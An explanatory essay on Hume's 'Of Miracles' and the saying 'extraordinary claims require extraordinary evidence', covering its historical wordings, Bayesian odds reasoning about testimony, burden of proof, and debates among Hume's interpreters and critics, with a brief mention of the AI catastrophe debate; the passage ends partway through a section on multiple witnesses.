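# Hume on miracles and the history of "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

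## What does the saying claim, and why is its meaning disputed?

"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is a rule of thumb that the less likely a claim looks at the outset, the more support it needs before a sensible person accepts it. The American astronomer Carl Sagan made the sentence famous in the late 1970s, but people usually trace the idea to David Hume's 1748 essay *Of Miracles*, about whether anyone should believe reports of miracles. People now also use the saying in the dispute over AI catastrophe, meaning that advanced AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Those who think such an outcome very improbable call it an extraordinary claim and ask for extraordinary evidence. Those who think it likely enough to require action now reply that *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, the title of one post, or go further and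 say that the promise of safety is the extraordinary claim.

Both sides of a dispute can quote the saying because "extraordinary" is open to interpretation. The geologist David Deming (2016) points out that Sagan never defined the word, and argues that the ambiguity has led to misuse. Critics invoke the saying to discredit research on scientific anomalies, and some have used it against mainstream hypotheses that already have substantial support. "Require" is also ambiguous. It might mean that someone must supply an argument, that belief should wait, or that nobody should act yet.

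### The main wordings

O'Toole (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, lists many versions of the saying, from 1708 onwards. The table covers only Hume, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the Geneva psychologist Théodore Flournoy, the American sociologist Marcello Truzzi, and Sagan. Laplace's wording of 1814 follows *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902), an English translation of the sixth French edition. The dates of Flournoy's book come from The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Flournoy, Théodore*. Loxton (2012), in *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence*, quotes Truzzi's letter. Mullins (2015), in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, found Sagan's sentence in a newspaper of December 1977.

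| Date | Author | Wording | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1748 | Hume | No testimony establishes a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it reports; even then, belief keeps only the force left "after deducting the inferior" | *Of Miracles* |
| 1810 | Laplace | The more extraordinary a fact is, "the more it needs to be supported by ..." | French text, in the English that O'Toole gives |
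| 1814 | Laplace | The more extraordinary the event is, "the greater the need of its being supported by strong proofs" | *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* |
| 1899 (English 1900) | Flournoy | "The weight of the evidence should be proportioned to the strangeness of the facts" | *From India to the Planet Mars* |
| 1975 | Truzzi | "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof" | Letter to *Parapsychology Review* |
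| 1977 | Sagan | "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" | *Washington Post*, 16 December |

### Testimony and the arithmetic of belief

Hume and Laplace were both thinking about testimony, which is a person's report that something happened, taken by someone else as evidence that it did. Hume held that people trust testimony only because experience has shown them that reports usually match the facts. They have found that memory is fairly reliable, that most people tend to tell the truth, and that liars feel shame when caught. The same experience teaches them when to be suspicious, such as when witnesses are few, contradict each other, have an interest in what they affirm, or insist too forcefully. Laplace held that testimony fails in two ways, when the witness deceives others or has been deceived. In either case there is a report without the event, and the hearer needs to know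 how often that happens compared with how often the event does.

Answering that requires two quantities. The prior probability of a claim is how probable it is before considering the evidence under discussion. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and does not change the probability of the claim, however vivid the evidence is.

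The two combine most simply in odds. Odds of 1 to 1,000 mean one chance that the claim is true against a thousand that it is false, a probability of 1 in 1,001. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with H for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

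Suppose a witness reports an event whose prior odds are 1 to 1,000. The witness would certainly report the event if it happened, and would have a 1 in 100 chance of reporting it, through a lie or a mistake, if it did not. The report is therefore 100 times as likely if the event happened as if it did not, which raises the odds to 1/1,000 × 100 = 1/10, a probability of about 9 per cent. Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,001 such situations, the event happens once and the witness reports it. In the other 1,000 it does not happen, but the witness reports it about ten times, so about one report in eleven is true.

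A witness who raises only one false alarm in 100 can still be far less than 99 per cent likely to be right about this event. The witness had a thousand occasions to make a false report, and made ten, but had only one occasion to make a true report.

The multiplication rule is a form of Bayes's theorem, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes. Laplace stated the theorem in words as the sixth of his principles of probability. On his version, the probability of a cause, once an event has occurred, is a fraction. The numerator multiplies the prior probability of the cause by the probability that this cause would produce the event. The denominator adds up the same product for every possible cause. Write the fraction once for "the claim is true" and once for "the claim is false", divide one by the other, and the shared denominator cancels. What remains is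 the odds formula. (Hume did the sum differently: he spoke of deducting the smaller number of observations from the greater. Putting Hume's argument into odds therefore involves some interpretation.)

In the example, evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 1,000 just to bring the event to even odds. A second witness, equally reliable and independent of the first, would multiply the odds by 100 again, to 10 to 1 in favour. A witness who only repeated the first one's story would add almost nothing.

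The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles* distinguishes categorical arguments, which aim to show that a conclusion is true or reasonable to believe, from confirmatory arguments, which aim only to show that it is more reasonable than it was without the evidence. The witness's report raised the odds a hundredfold but still left the event improbable, so it confirms the event without establishing it. In such a case, a skeptic is wrong to say that there is "no evidence", and a believer is wrong to think that strong evidence has settled the matter.

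The formula shows how far a report should shift someone's odds, but not what odds they should start with. Someone who started at 1 to 10 would end at 10 to 1 in favour, while someone who started at 1 to 1,000 would reach only 1 to 10 after the same report and would still disbelieve it. They would disagree despite having the same view of the witness and the arithmetic. Laplace called the weighing of unequal starting possibilities "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance", and traced much disagreement to differences in what people know. One can count the coloured balls in an urn, but there is nothing so simple to count for telepathy or for a technology that does not yet exist. Much of the dispute over the saying is about these starting odds, or priors.

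### Burden of proof and standard of evidence

The burden of proof determines who must supply evidence or lose the argument, while the standard of evidence determines how much evidence is enough. In court, a criminal prosecutor and a civil claimant both carry a burden of proof, but the prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, while the claimant usually needs only to show that it is more probable than not.

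Discussions of the saying often confuse who has the burden of proof with how much evidence is needed to meet it. Truzzi was founding co-chairman of CSICOP, the American committee around which the scientific skeptics (a movement that examines claims of the paranormal) organised from 1976. In a 1987 essay he wrote that the burden of proof in science falls on the claimant, and that it grows heavier as the claim grows more extraordinary. Strictly, it is the amount of evidence needed to meet the burden that grows, since a person either has the burden or does not.

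Truzzi was clearer about who carries the burden of proof. An agnostic who calls a claim "not proved" has asserted nothing and so has nothing to prove. But a critic who says that a UFO was really a giant plasma, or that the subject of a telepathy experiment cheated, has made a claim and must support it with evidence. Showing that the subject had an opportunity to cheat weakens the experiment but does not prove cheating. Truzzi added that some denials are extraordinary enough to carry a heavier burden of proof than usual.

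The odds formula includes neither a standard of proof nor a burden of proof. A standard sets the final odds at which a person will believe a claim. A burden determines who loses when no evidence arrives, whereas the formula leaves the odds where they began, and for some claims those odds are quite high.

The saying's wording also fits two different standards of evidence. Suppose someone accepts any claim that reaches odds of 10 to 1 in favour. A claim that starts at even odds needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, one that starts at 1 to 1,000 needs a ratio of 10,000, and one that starts at 1 to a million needs ten million. The threshold is the same each time, but less probable claims need stronger evidence to reach it. A stricter reading also raises the threshold, to say 1,000 to 1 in favour, for anything that would overturn established science. Such a claim starting at 1 to 1,000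 then needs a ratio of a million. The first standard follows from the arithmetic alone, but the stricter one needs a further argument, perhaps about the consequences of being wrong.

### Five questions for each formulation

The wordings in the table look like versions of one idea. Five questions bring out where they part.

1. Is it about testimony, or about all evidence? Hume's maxim mentions only testimony. Truzzi's letter of 1975, which Loxton quotes, also has a witness in it, who reports seeing either two men shaking hands or two men floating in the air. But Truzzi's rule covers claims of every kind, and Sagan's "evidence" takes in photographs, measurements and experiments. The case against a witness draws on what experience teaches about lying and error in people. An instrument goes wrong in other ways, and a forecast has no eyewitnesses at all.

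2. What makes a claim extraordinary? For Hume a miracle violates a law of nature, while a marvellous event is only very unusual. Laplace called events extraordinary when they belong to a class with very few members among all the possible ones. Truzzi, in *On the Extraordinary* (1978), measured a claim against what current scientific theory leads one to expect, and treated the result as a matter of degree. These tests can disagree. An adult 30 inches tall, to take Truzzi's example, would astonish most people and contradict nothing in science.

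3. What does it demand? Hume sets the improbability of the event against the improbability that the testimony is false. Flournoy asks for a proportion between evidence and strangeness. Truzzi's "proof" sounds more final than Sagan's "evidence", and neither word settles whether a large heap of ordinary evidence would do or whether the evidence must itself be of some unusual kind.

4. Can anyone meet the demand? In the odds formula any prior above zero gives way to a large enough likelihood ratio, but the possibility of error puts a ceiling on that ratio. If a witness would give a false report once in 100 times, the report can never multiply the odds by more than 100, however sincere the witness is. Laplace, in a passage that Loxton quotes, thought some things "so extraordinary that nothing can balance their improbability". Truzzi described the same difficulty from the other side: parapsychologists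 met critics who asked for so much that nothing, it seemed, would ever convince them. A rule that nothing could satisfy needs a different defence from one that merely sets a high bar.

5. Does it govern belief, or action? At odds of 1 to 10 it is reasonable to think that the witness's event did not happen. Whether to ignore a warning at those odds is another matter. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Almost nobody, the article observes, would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Ten per cent is close to the 9 per cent at which the witness's report left the event, and a passenger could think a crash improbable at that figure and still refuse to board.

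## What does Hume argue in "Of Miracles"?

Hume thought of his argument in the 1730s, in the cloisters of the Jesuit college at La Flèche in France, while a Jesuit was telling him about a miracle that had supposedly happened in the convent. Hume's reply briefly stumped the man, who then objected that it could not be sound because it would count against the miracles of the Gospels as much as against Catholic ones. *Hume and Catholic Miracles* quotes the letter in which Hume told this story years later to George Campbell, one of his critics. Hume wrote that he had "thought proper to admit" the objection "as a sufficient answer", but in print he accepted that his argument counted against the Gospel miracles too.

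Hume had meant to discuss miracles in his first book, *A Treatise of Human Nature*, but left them out from prudence, according to Fogelin's *A Defense of Hume on Miracles* (2003). "Of Miracles" came out in 1748 as the tenth section of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (Harvard Classics edition, 1910). In the first of its two parts, Hume works out how to weigh a witness's word against the improbability of the event, assuming for the sake of argument that the witness is as good as a witness can be. In the second, he drops that assumption and argues that no miracle has ever had witnesses of that quality.

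### Belief in proportion to the evidence

Part 1 starts from the premise that experience is the only guide to matters of fact, and that it is fallible. Someone who expects better weather in a week of June than in a week of December reasons well but may still be disappointed. People know in advance that this can happen because they have seen June weather vary, whereas they have never seen anyone escape death. Hume concludes that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence".

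Hume calls an argument from experience without exceptions a "proof" and one from mixed experience a "probability". A proof in this sense leaves no room for doubt, as with the argument that all men must die, but it is not a mathematical demonstration. Hume still let proofs differ in strength, as Millican (2025) notes in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*. He had to, because he goes on to set one proof against another. In a letter of 1761, he wrote that a stronger proof overcomes a weaker one.

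When experience is mixed, Hume subtracts the smaller number of observations from the larger. 100 observations against 50 leave 50, which supports only "a doubtful expectation", while 100 against one leave 99, which supports "a pretty strong degree of assurance". He does not explain how to turn the remainder into a degree of belief. The remainder alone cannot measure it, because 50 observations against none would also leave 50, even though that experience is uniform. Dividing the remainder by the total number of observations gives something closer to what Hume seems to want: 50/150, or a third, in the first case and 99/101, or 98 per cent, in the second. A modern reader would probably skip the subtraction and say that the event happened in two cases out of three, or in 100 out of 101.

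### Testimony and unusual events

Hume's next premise is that testimony gets its authority only from experience. A kind of report that has always turned out true therefore counts as a proof, and a kind that has sometimes turned out false counts as a probability.

The content of the report matters too. When a witness reports something that people have seldom observed, Hume sees "a contest of two opposite experiences". Our experience of witnesses favours the report, while our experience of the world counts against the event. The weaker experience cancels part of the stronger, and only the remainder can support a belief, so the same witness's word gives less support to a more unusual event. Hume cites a Roman proverb: "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato." Cato was a byword for integrity, so the proverb meant that a story could be too unlikely to believe even from an honest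 witness.

In 1690, John Locke made an exception for miracles, holding that strangeness does not make fair testimony less credible when a supernatural event suits the purposes of a God who can change the course of nature (quoted in Millican's 2025 lecture *Weighing Up Hume on Miracles*). Hume rejects this exception. In Part 2, he argues that people know what such a God does only from their experience of the ordinary course of nature, so God's omnipotence does not make a miracle "a whit more probable".

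### The Indian prince

Hume distinguishes events that are only very unusual, which he calls marvellous or extraordinary, from events that break a law of nature. His example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Hume thinks the prince "reasoned justly" and naturally needed very strong testimony to change his mind. But ice was not a miracle, even for him, because he knew only how water behaves in a warm climate, not in a Russian winter. The reports were "not contrary to his experience", but they were also "not conformable to it".

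In a long note, Hume adds that the prince could not have worked out by analogy that water freezes. Water passes "in a moment" from liquid to solid at the freezing point, rather than thickening gradually as it cools, so a reasonable person who had felt only mild cold would guess wrong. This makes freezing extraordinary, but to be miraculous it would have to go against uniform experience "in cases where all the circumstances are the same". The people of Sumatra had always seen their own rivers flow, and Hume says that they ought to treat a frozen river at home as a prodigy, while a frozen river in Moscow should only surprise them.

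The distinction depends on what the hearer has had the chance to observe. The prince had a gap in his evidence, whereas someone who hears that a dead man has come back to life has, on Hume's view, an enormous amount of evidence on that point. Millican explains that the example is important to the argument because, without some such distinction, Hume might seem to forbid anyone to accept a report of a surprising new phenomenon, and science could not advance.

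### Proof against proof, and the maxim

Hume mainly defines a miracle as "a violation of the laws of nature", which "a firm and unalterable experience" has established. His examples of these laws include that lead does not hang unsupported in the air, that fire consumes wood, and that water puts fire out. A healthy man's sudden death is not a miracle, because people have seen it happen, if rarely, but a dead man's return to life would be one, because nobody has observed it "in any age or country". The size of the effect is irrelevant, so a feather that rises when the wind is very slightly too weak to lift it is as real a miracle as a house that rises into the air. In a note, Hume gives a narrower definition, which also requires that a deity or "some invisible agent" caused the event.

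Millican takes "uniform experience" to mean the experience of the person judging, extended by reports that this person already trusts. The phrase cannot mean that nobody has ever seen an exception, because every report of a miracle would then be false before anyone examined it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander George similarly argues that Hume's miracle violates a well-confirmed generalisation rather than a regularity with no exceptions.

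If the testimony is also excellent, from witnesses of a kind that has never yet erred, there is "proof against proof", and the stronger must prevail. Hume draws from this his maxim that no testimony is enough to establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it reports. When someone tells him that a dead man was restored to life, he asks whether it is more probable that this person should "deceive or be deceived" or that the event really happened, and he rejects whichever would be the greater miracle.

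Millican's lecture includes a medical case in which the maxim works well. A genetic disease affects one person in a million, a test for it errs once in a thousand, and someone tests positive. An error by the test would be far less surprising than the disease, so by the maxim the result does not establish that the person is ill. Counting people confirms this. Among a billion people, 1,000 have the disease and 999 of them test positive, but so do 999,999 of the healthy. Only about one positive result in 1,002 is correct. (Millican thinks that the maxim fails in more complicated cases, and critics since Hume's own day have pressed examples of that sort.)

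People often leave out the second half of the maxim, where Hume says that even when testimony passes the test, there is "a mutual destruction of arguments", and the stronger side gives only as much assurance as remains "after deducting the inferior". Hume attaches no numbers to proofs, but to use invented ones, if the case against a miracle had a force of 1,000 and the testimony a force of 1,010, the testimony would win by 10. A hearer should then lean towards believing the witnesses, but with much less confidence than if the same witnesses had reported a shipwreck.

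### Why actual testimony falls short

Hume opens Part 2 by admitting that he has been "a great deal too liberal" in supposing that testimony for a miracle might amount to a proof. He gives four reasons for thinking that it never has.

One of Hume's arguments against believing reports of miracles is that no miracle in history has met all his conditions for reliable testimony. There must be enough witnesses, and they must have enough sense and education to be safe from delusion, undoubted integrity, and a reputation to lose. The event must also have happened in public, in a well-known part of the world, where others would have exposed a fraud.

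Hume also distrusts reports of miracles because people enjoy wonder. They reject moderately improbable stories, yet accept utterly absurd ones more readily because they are absurd. He compares this to gossip in country towns, where the whole neighbourhood says two young people of equal rank will marry once they have seen each other twice. Religion gives people stronger motives to believe or spread such stories. A believer may imagine things, or may know that a story is false and keep telling it "with the best intentions in the world", for the sake of a holy cause.

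Hume also observes that such stories abound chiefly among "ignorant and barbarous nations" and grow rarer as histories approach the present. His example is Alexander, a false prophet of the second century who started out in Paphlagonia, on the Black Sea coast of what is now Turkey. His fame spread to Rome, and the emperor Marcus Aurelius came to trust his prophecies. Hume thinks the philosophers of Athens would have exposed Alexander at once if he had started there. Hume writes with contempt for whole peoples here, but his argument depends only on the claim that impostures do best where nobody can check them.

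Hume's last reason starts from the assumption that the religions of ancient Rome, Turkey, Siam and China cannot all be true. Any evidence for a miracle that supports one of them is therefore indirect evidence against the others and their miracles. He compares this to a judge hearing two witnesses accuse a man of a crime and two others swear that he was two hundred leagues away at the time. The comparison fits religions that exclude each other better than it fits polytheism, since a polytheist can accept the miracles of both Apollo and Athena.

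### Well-attested miracles that Hume rejects

Hume then picks out miracles with unusually good witnesses. The Roman historian Tacitus reports that the emperor Vespasian cured a blind man in Alexandria with his spittle and a lame man with a touch of his foot. Hume describes Vespasian as a grave old man who never acted as if he were divine, and Tacitus as a candid historian who was not prone to superstition. He adds that the eyewitnesses kept to their story after the emperor's family had lost power and could no longer reward them. Hume says it would be hard to imagine stronger evidence "for so gross and so palpable a falsehood".

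Hume tells a story about the French politician Cardinal de Retz, who saw a doorkeeper with two legs at the cathedral in Saragossa, Spain. The canons assured him that the man had been missing a leg for years and had recovered it by rubbing holy oil on the stump, and the townspeople agreed. Hume commends the cardinal for seeing that he could reject the story without working out how the fraud was done. *Hume on the Best Attested Miracles* points out that de Retz never said he disbelieved it. Hume inferred his disbelief from his reputation as a freethinker.

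The third case was recent. After 1727, people reported cures at the Paris tomb of François de Pâris, whom Hume calls the Abbé Paris. He was a holy man of the Jansenists, a Catholic movement many of whose doctrines the pope had condemned. Judges "of unquestioned integrity" heard the evidence on the spot, and the Jesuits, who were learned, hostile and backed by the civil authorities, never managed to refute it. In a footnote added in 1750, Hume mentioned 120 witnesses to a single cure. He argues that we can oppose nothing to "such a cloud of witnesses" except "the absolute impossibility or miraculous nature of the events", and that reasonable people will consider this alone a sufficient refutation.

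This seems to contradict Hume's earlier claim that no miracle ever had enough honest, educated witnesses in a celebrated place. The Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace found it "almost incredible" that Hume had written both passages. *Hume on the Best Attested Miracles* resolves the puzzle by considering Hume's readers, who were mostly British Protestants. Only three years earlier, a rebel army had tried to put a Catholic king on the throne, and these readers assumed that Catholic miracles were bogus. Hume could therefore praise the Paris witnesses as highly as he liked and leave his readers with an awkward inference. If the evidence for the Paris cures is better than the evidence for biblical miracles, and nobody ought to believe in the Paris cures, then nobody ought to believe in biblical miracles either.

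The footnote supports this interpretation. Hume first pretends to be shocked that anyone would compare the cures with the miracles of Christ, then remarks that, considered merely as human testimony, the Jansenist reports "much surpass the other in evidence and authority". In 1756 he added a case with more eminent witnesses. Pascal's niece had recovered from an infected eye after being touched with a supposed thorn from Christ's crown, and both Pascal and the dramatist Racine vouched for the cure.

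The inference would not persuade a Jansenist, who could accept the comparison and believe in both sets of miracles. Hume relies on Part 1 to show that the Paris cures did not happen. He sides with a doctor, Jean-Baptiste Silva, who examined a woman supposedly cured of paralysis and concluded that she could not have been as ill as the witnesses said, because nobody recovers so completely so quickly. Her defenders replied that the speed of the recovery was the miracle, and that Silva had provided the best proof of it.

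### The eight days of darkness and the dead queen

Near the end of Part 2, Hume concludes that testimony can never prove a miracle firmly enough for a religion to rest on it. He asks readers to notice that this conclusion is restricted to religion. He allows that there may be other "miracles, or violations of the usual course of nature" that testimony could prove, though perhaps history contains none. He then invents one story that he would believe and one that he would not.

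Hume first supposes that all authors in all languages agree that total darkness covered the whole earth for eight days from 1 January 1600. He also supposes that the story is still widely told, and that travellers return from abroad with the same account, "without the least variation or contradiction". In that case, he says, philosophers ought to accept the event as certain and look for its causes.

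In the second, all the historians of England agree that Queen Elizabeth died on that same day. (She really died in 1603.) Her physicians and the whole court saw the body, and Parliament proclaimed her successor. After a month in the grave she reappeared, took back the throne and governed for three more years. Hume would be surprised that so many historians agreed, but he "should not have the least inclination to believe" it. He would accept that there had been a funeral and a successor, and conclude that the queen had faked her death. He would hold to this even if told that she was too wise to try such a trick and had almost nothing to gain by it. "The knavery and folly of men" are so common that he would sooner believe in any combination of them than in a resurrection.

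Hume gives two reasons for treating the stories differently. The testimony for the darkness is far wider, coming from every nation rather than only from English historians. The darkness is also somewhat analogous to the decay people have seen in nature, whereas nothing they have seen resembles a return from the grave. His remarks about the queen imply a third difference, that a court could fake a death but no conspiracy could make the whole world remember a darkness that never happened. In terms of the odds formula, the reports of darkness would be very hard to explain if there had been none, while the reports about Elizabeth would be much easier to explain if she had never died.

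Hume then supposes that someone had used the queen's return to support a new religion. That circumstance, he says, would be "a full proof of a cheat", and sensible people would reject the story "without farther examination". The return would be no more contrary to nature than before, but the same number of witnesses would be weaker evidence for it because, he argues, people lie and deceive themselves about religious miracles more often than about any other matter of fact.

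### Could any testimony be enough?

On the traditional reading, Hume concludes that no testimony could ever establish a miracle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, all of his contemporaries seem to have read him that way. Some teachers still do, as in the university lecture *Hume on Miracles*, which presents him as arguing that no eyewitness report could ever be adequate and that none has even come close. Several of his sentences fit this reading. He calls the proof against a miracle "as entire as any argument from experience can possibly be imagined". If no proof could be stronger, the best possible testimony could only equal it, and subtracting one from the other would leave nothing in the miracle's favor. He approves of de Retz's conclusion that a miracle resting on "any human testimony" deserves derision more than argument. He also thinks the miraculous nature of the Paris cures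 is enough by itself to refute their witnesses. C. D. Broad and, more recently, Robert Larmer have read him as setting a standard that nothing could meet.

Fogelin argues that it is a misreading to take Hume as saying that testimony could never establish a miracle. Hume says that no testimony for a miracle "has ever amounted to a probability, much less to a proof", which is a claim about the historical record. Fogelin reads the two parts of the essay as a single argument, in which Part 1 sets a very high standard for testimony and Part 2 argues that no actual report has met it. He rejects the view that Part 1 was meant to settle the matter alone, with Part 2 as a supplement. Antony Flew had already held that testimony could meet Hume's standard in principle, and Millican agrees that Hume's maxim does not rule this out. Fogelin's earlier article *What Hume Actually Said About Miracles* found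 a stronger argument in the text. It used Hume's own sentences to piece together an argument, independent of the particular testimony, against the existence of any miracle.

The wording of the maxim favours the view in Fogelin's book. Hume writes that only "an opposite proof, which is superior" could make a miracle credible, and that if a witness's falsehood would be a greater miracle than the event he reports, "then, and not till then" can he command belief. These would be odd conditions to state if Hume thought nobody could meet them. The story of the eight days of darkness is weaker support than it seems, because Hume introduces it as a possible miracle but then says philosophers should look for its causes, as if it were a rare natural event.

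Hume's letter of 1761 is better evidence. Campbell had accused him of giving up his own argument by allowing that testimony could prove the darkness. Hume replied that all the testimony ever given for a miracle, or that ever will be given, is "a subject of derision". He wrote that he could still, without contradiction, imagine testimony for a particular miracle that might "amount to a full proof of it". That is very close to Fogelin's reading, though Hume wrote the letter thirteen years after the essay and in answer to a critic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some of Hume's defenders deny that Part 1 is a complete argument partly because they fear it would not be a very good one, and the stronger argument has been hugely influential whether or not Hume meant it.

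Whether Hume's standard of evidence is very high or impossible to meet makes little difference to new reports of religious miracles, since he expects them to fail either way. It matters much more for the later saying that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence," because asking for evidence is pointless if none could persuade a skeptic.

### Hume's answers to the five questions

1. **Testimony or all evidence?** The maxim covers only testimony, although Hume also applies his reasoning to prophecies. The principle behind it, that belief should follow the evidence, covers everything. The essay contains no separate rule for people who see a miracle themselves, or for physical traces that an event might leave.

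2. **What makes a claim extraordinary?** Conflict with past experience does. A marvellous event is rare or unfamiliar, and a miracle contradicts what people have always found in the same circumstances. Hume's test therefore depends on who is judging, since ice was extraordinary to the prince and ordinary to a Russian.

3. **What does he demand?** For marvellous events he wants stronger testimony the more unusual the event is. For miracles he wants testimony whose falsehood would be more miraculous still, and even then he discounts the belief that results. He does not ask for evidence of a special kind. The testimony for the darkness consists of ordinary reports, in enormous numbers and from independent places.

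4. **Can anyone meet the demand?** In principle yes, if Fogelin is right and the letter of 1761 is a fair guide. Hume did not expect it ever to happen, least of all for a miracle that served to found a religion.

5. **Belief or action?** The maxim governs what may "command my belief or opinion". Hume mentions in passing that Marcus Aurelius staked a military expedition on Alexander's prophecies, but he never discusses what to do about a report that is too weak to believe and too serious to ignore. He does recommend one policy, a "general resolution" never to pay attention to testimony for religious miracles. This goes further than the maxim, because a person can disbelieve a report and still think it worth checking.

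## Does Hume's argument survive its critics?

Hume's essay soon drew replies. George Campbell, to whom Hume told the story of the Jesuit, published *A Dissertation on Miracles* in 1762, and mathematicians joined the debate as probability theory developed. The harshest modern critic is the American philosopher of science John Earman, who argues in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) that most of the essay is unoriginal and that the original parts are wrong. Earman finds nothing attractive in Christian theology, and he thinks a good account of evidence should give little credibility to most reported miracles, perhaps all of them. But he also thinks that such an account must allow good enough evidence to establish a resurrection or a UFO landing, and that Hume's account cannot do both.

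### Is the maxim trivial?

Campbell thought Hume's maxim trivial, and Earman agrees. Suppose someone has heard the testimony for a miracle and has taken account of everything else they know. Either the miracle happened or the testimony is false. If "more miraculous" means "less probable", the maxim tells this person to believe in the miracle only if

P(miracle | testimony) > P(no miracle | testimony)

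These two probabilities must add up to 1, as *'Hume's Theorem' Concerning Miracles* (1993) points out, so the condition is just that the miracle is more probable than not, given the testimony. Earman calls this a "correct but unhelpful principle" (quoted in Millican 2013). Someone who believes every miracle in the Bible could accept the principle and say that the biblical testimony satisfies it.

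Earman (1993) had been kinder in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*. He thought that making the maxim a platitude counted in favour of this reading, since Hume calls it a "general maxim". The philosophers Donald Gillies and Jordan Sobel looked for a reading with more content. They compare two probabilities from before anyone has testified: that the event happens, and that it does not happen but the witness reports it anyway. Earman shows that an event can pass this test and still be improbable once reported. Suppose the event happens 10 times in 10,000 and is falsely reported 8 times in 10,000, so it passes. If the witness would report a real event only half the time, true reports come 5 times in 10,000, and any given report is more likely to be false than true.

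Millican has a different defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out and rejects. He grants that the maxim is trivial if it concerns the probability that one particular report is false, but he thinks Hume had in mind kinds of testimony, each with a typical rate of falsehood. The medical test that errs once in a thousand is an example, because people know its error rate before they read anyone's result. That error rate and the frequency of the disease need not add up to 1, so the patient learns something by comparing them.

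The Encyclopedia argues that the maxim now has content but gives bad advice. It cites the Victorian logician John Venn, who observed that a witness's reliability varies with the subject and the circumstances, so an average over all the witness's statements is a poor guide to any one of them. For example, a newspaper might get one detail in a hundred wrong, mostly names and dates, and report that the town hall burned down last night. If town halls burn down on one night in a million, an error by the newspaper looks far more likely than the fire, and a reader who followed the maxim would reject the story. That would be foolish, because newspapers hardly ever make that kind of mistake.

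Millican could reply that the relevant kind is "newspaper reports of fires at well-known buildings", which are almost always true. Hume also uses a narrower kind when he says that testimony to religious miracles has an especially bad record. But the more circumstances the description of a kind includes, the closer it comes to describing a single report, and for a single report the maxim is trivial.

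Even so, the maxim does direct attention to the right comparison. If a witness would almost certainly report a real miracle, the odds in favour of the miracle after the testimony are roughly

P(miracle) / P(testimony | no miracle)

The hearer therefore has to ask how often such testimony would arise without a miracle, which is different from asking whether the witness is generally honest. Earman's 1993 article gives an example in which the prior probability of a religious miracle is one in 100 million. A Humean can argue that believers are prone to self-deception and some will lie for their faith, so the chance of a false report is surely much greater than that. Earman finds "an appealing common sense core" in this argument, but he adds that probability theory does not supply the numbers, and that a believer who uses different ones has made no mistake in reasoning.

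### Does "uniform experience" assume what is in dispute?

Hume says that nobody has observed a dead man's return to life "in any age or country". But some people have reported observing one. If they were right, experience is not uniform, and Hume seems able to call it uniform only because he has already rejected their reports.

Millican avoids this circle by reading "uniform experience" as the judge's own experience together with reports the judge already trusts. His reading leaves open how strongly such experience counts against a new report. Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes's death, replied to Hume that a miracle differs from past experience but does not contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains the point with the resurrection of Jesus. The case against it would be as strong as Hume supposes only if all mankind had watched the tomb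 that morning and testified that nothing happened. People have instead seen a great many other dead men stay dead, which is a good reason to expect the same of Jesus but is an inference from other cases. Price in effect treats the resurrection like the Indian prince's ice, which Hume had called "not contrary" to the prince's experience.

Hume's defenders have tried a weaker premise. Vanderburgh (2005), in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, cites Peter Fosl's suggestion that experience need not be free of exceptions, as long as the evidence for the laws of nature is the best that people have for anything. Testimony could then at most equal that evidence, and if it did, we should suspend judgement. This version assumes nothing about whether past reports were true, but it does assume that testimony can never be stronger than the evidence for a law, which Hume's mathematical critics deny.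 Yann Schmitt, in a paper also titled *Hume on Miracles*, concedes that Hume begs the question because he never seriously considers a miracle without a natural explanation, but argues that begging the question in this way need not be irrational.

Earman and Vanderburgh also disagree about how improbable Hume thought a miracle was. Earman takes Hume's "proof" from uniform experience to mean that an exception has a probability of zero. No testimony could then make any difference, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Earman objects that scientists spend years and large sums looking for events nobody has observed, such as the decay of a proton, which would make no sense if the probability were zero. Price had similarly argued that if a solid of unknown shape landed on the same face a million times, nobody could be certain that it would do so on the next throw. The philosopher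 Alan Hájek adds that if events unlike anything in past experience were maximally improbable, people would have to disbelieve every spectacular scientific discovery.

Vanderburgh replies that Hume never meant that miracles have zero probability. Even the strongest "proof" from experience leaves the opposite possible, and Hume says plainly that the sun might not rise tomorrow. The text supports Vanderburgh on this point, as does Hume's letter of 1761, where he allows that testimony might prove a miracle. But this defence weakens Hume's argument, because enough evidence can overcome any improbability short of zero.

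### Can enough witnesses outweigh any improbability?

The English mathematician Charles Babbage argued in his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837) that enough independent witnesses can supply the evidence a miracle requires, provided they tell the truth more often than not. However improbable the miracle, he wrote, "it is ALWAYS possible to assign a number of independent witnesses" whose agreement in a falsehood would be even more improbable (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia). Rodney Holder and Earman have since restated the argument in modern terms.

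Let p be the probability that a witness reports the miracle if it happened, and q the probability that the same witness reports it if it did not. If n witnesses are equally reliable and independent,

odds after n reports = odds before × (p/q)ⁿ

If p is greater than q, each new witness multiplies the odds by the same factor greater than 1, so with enough witnesses the odds will exceed any given level.

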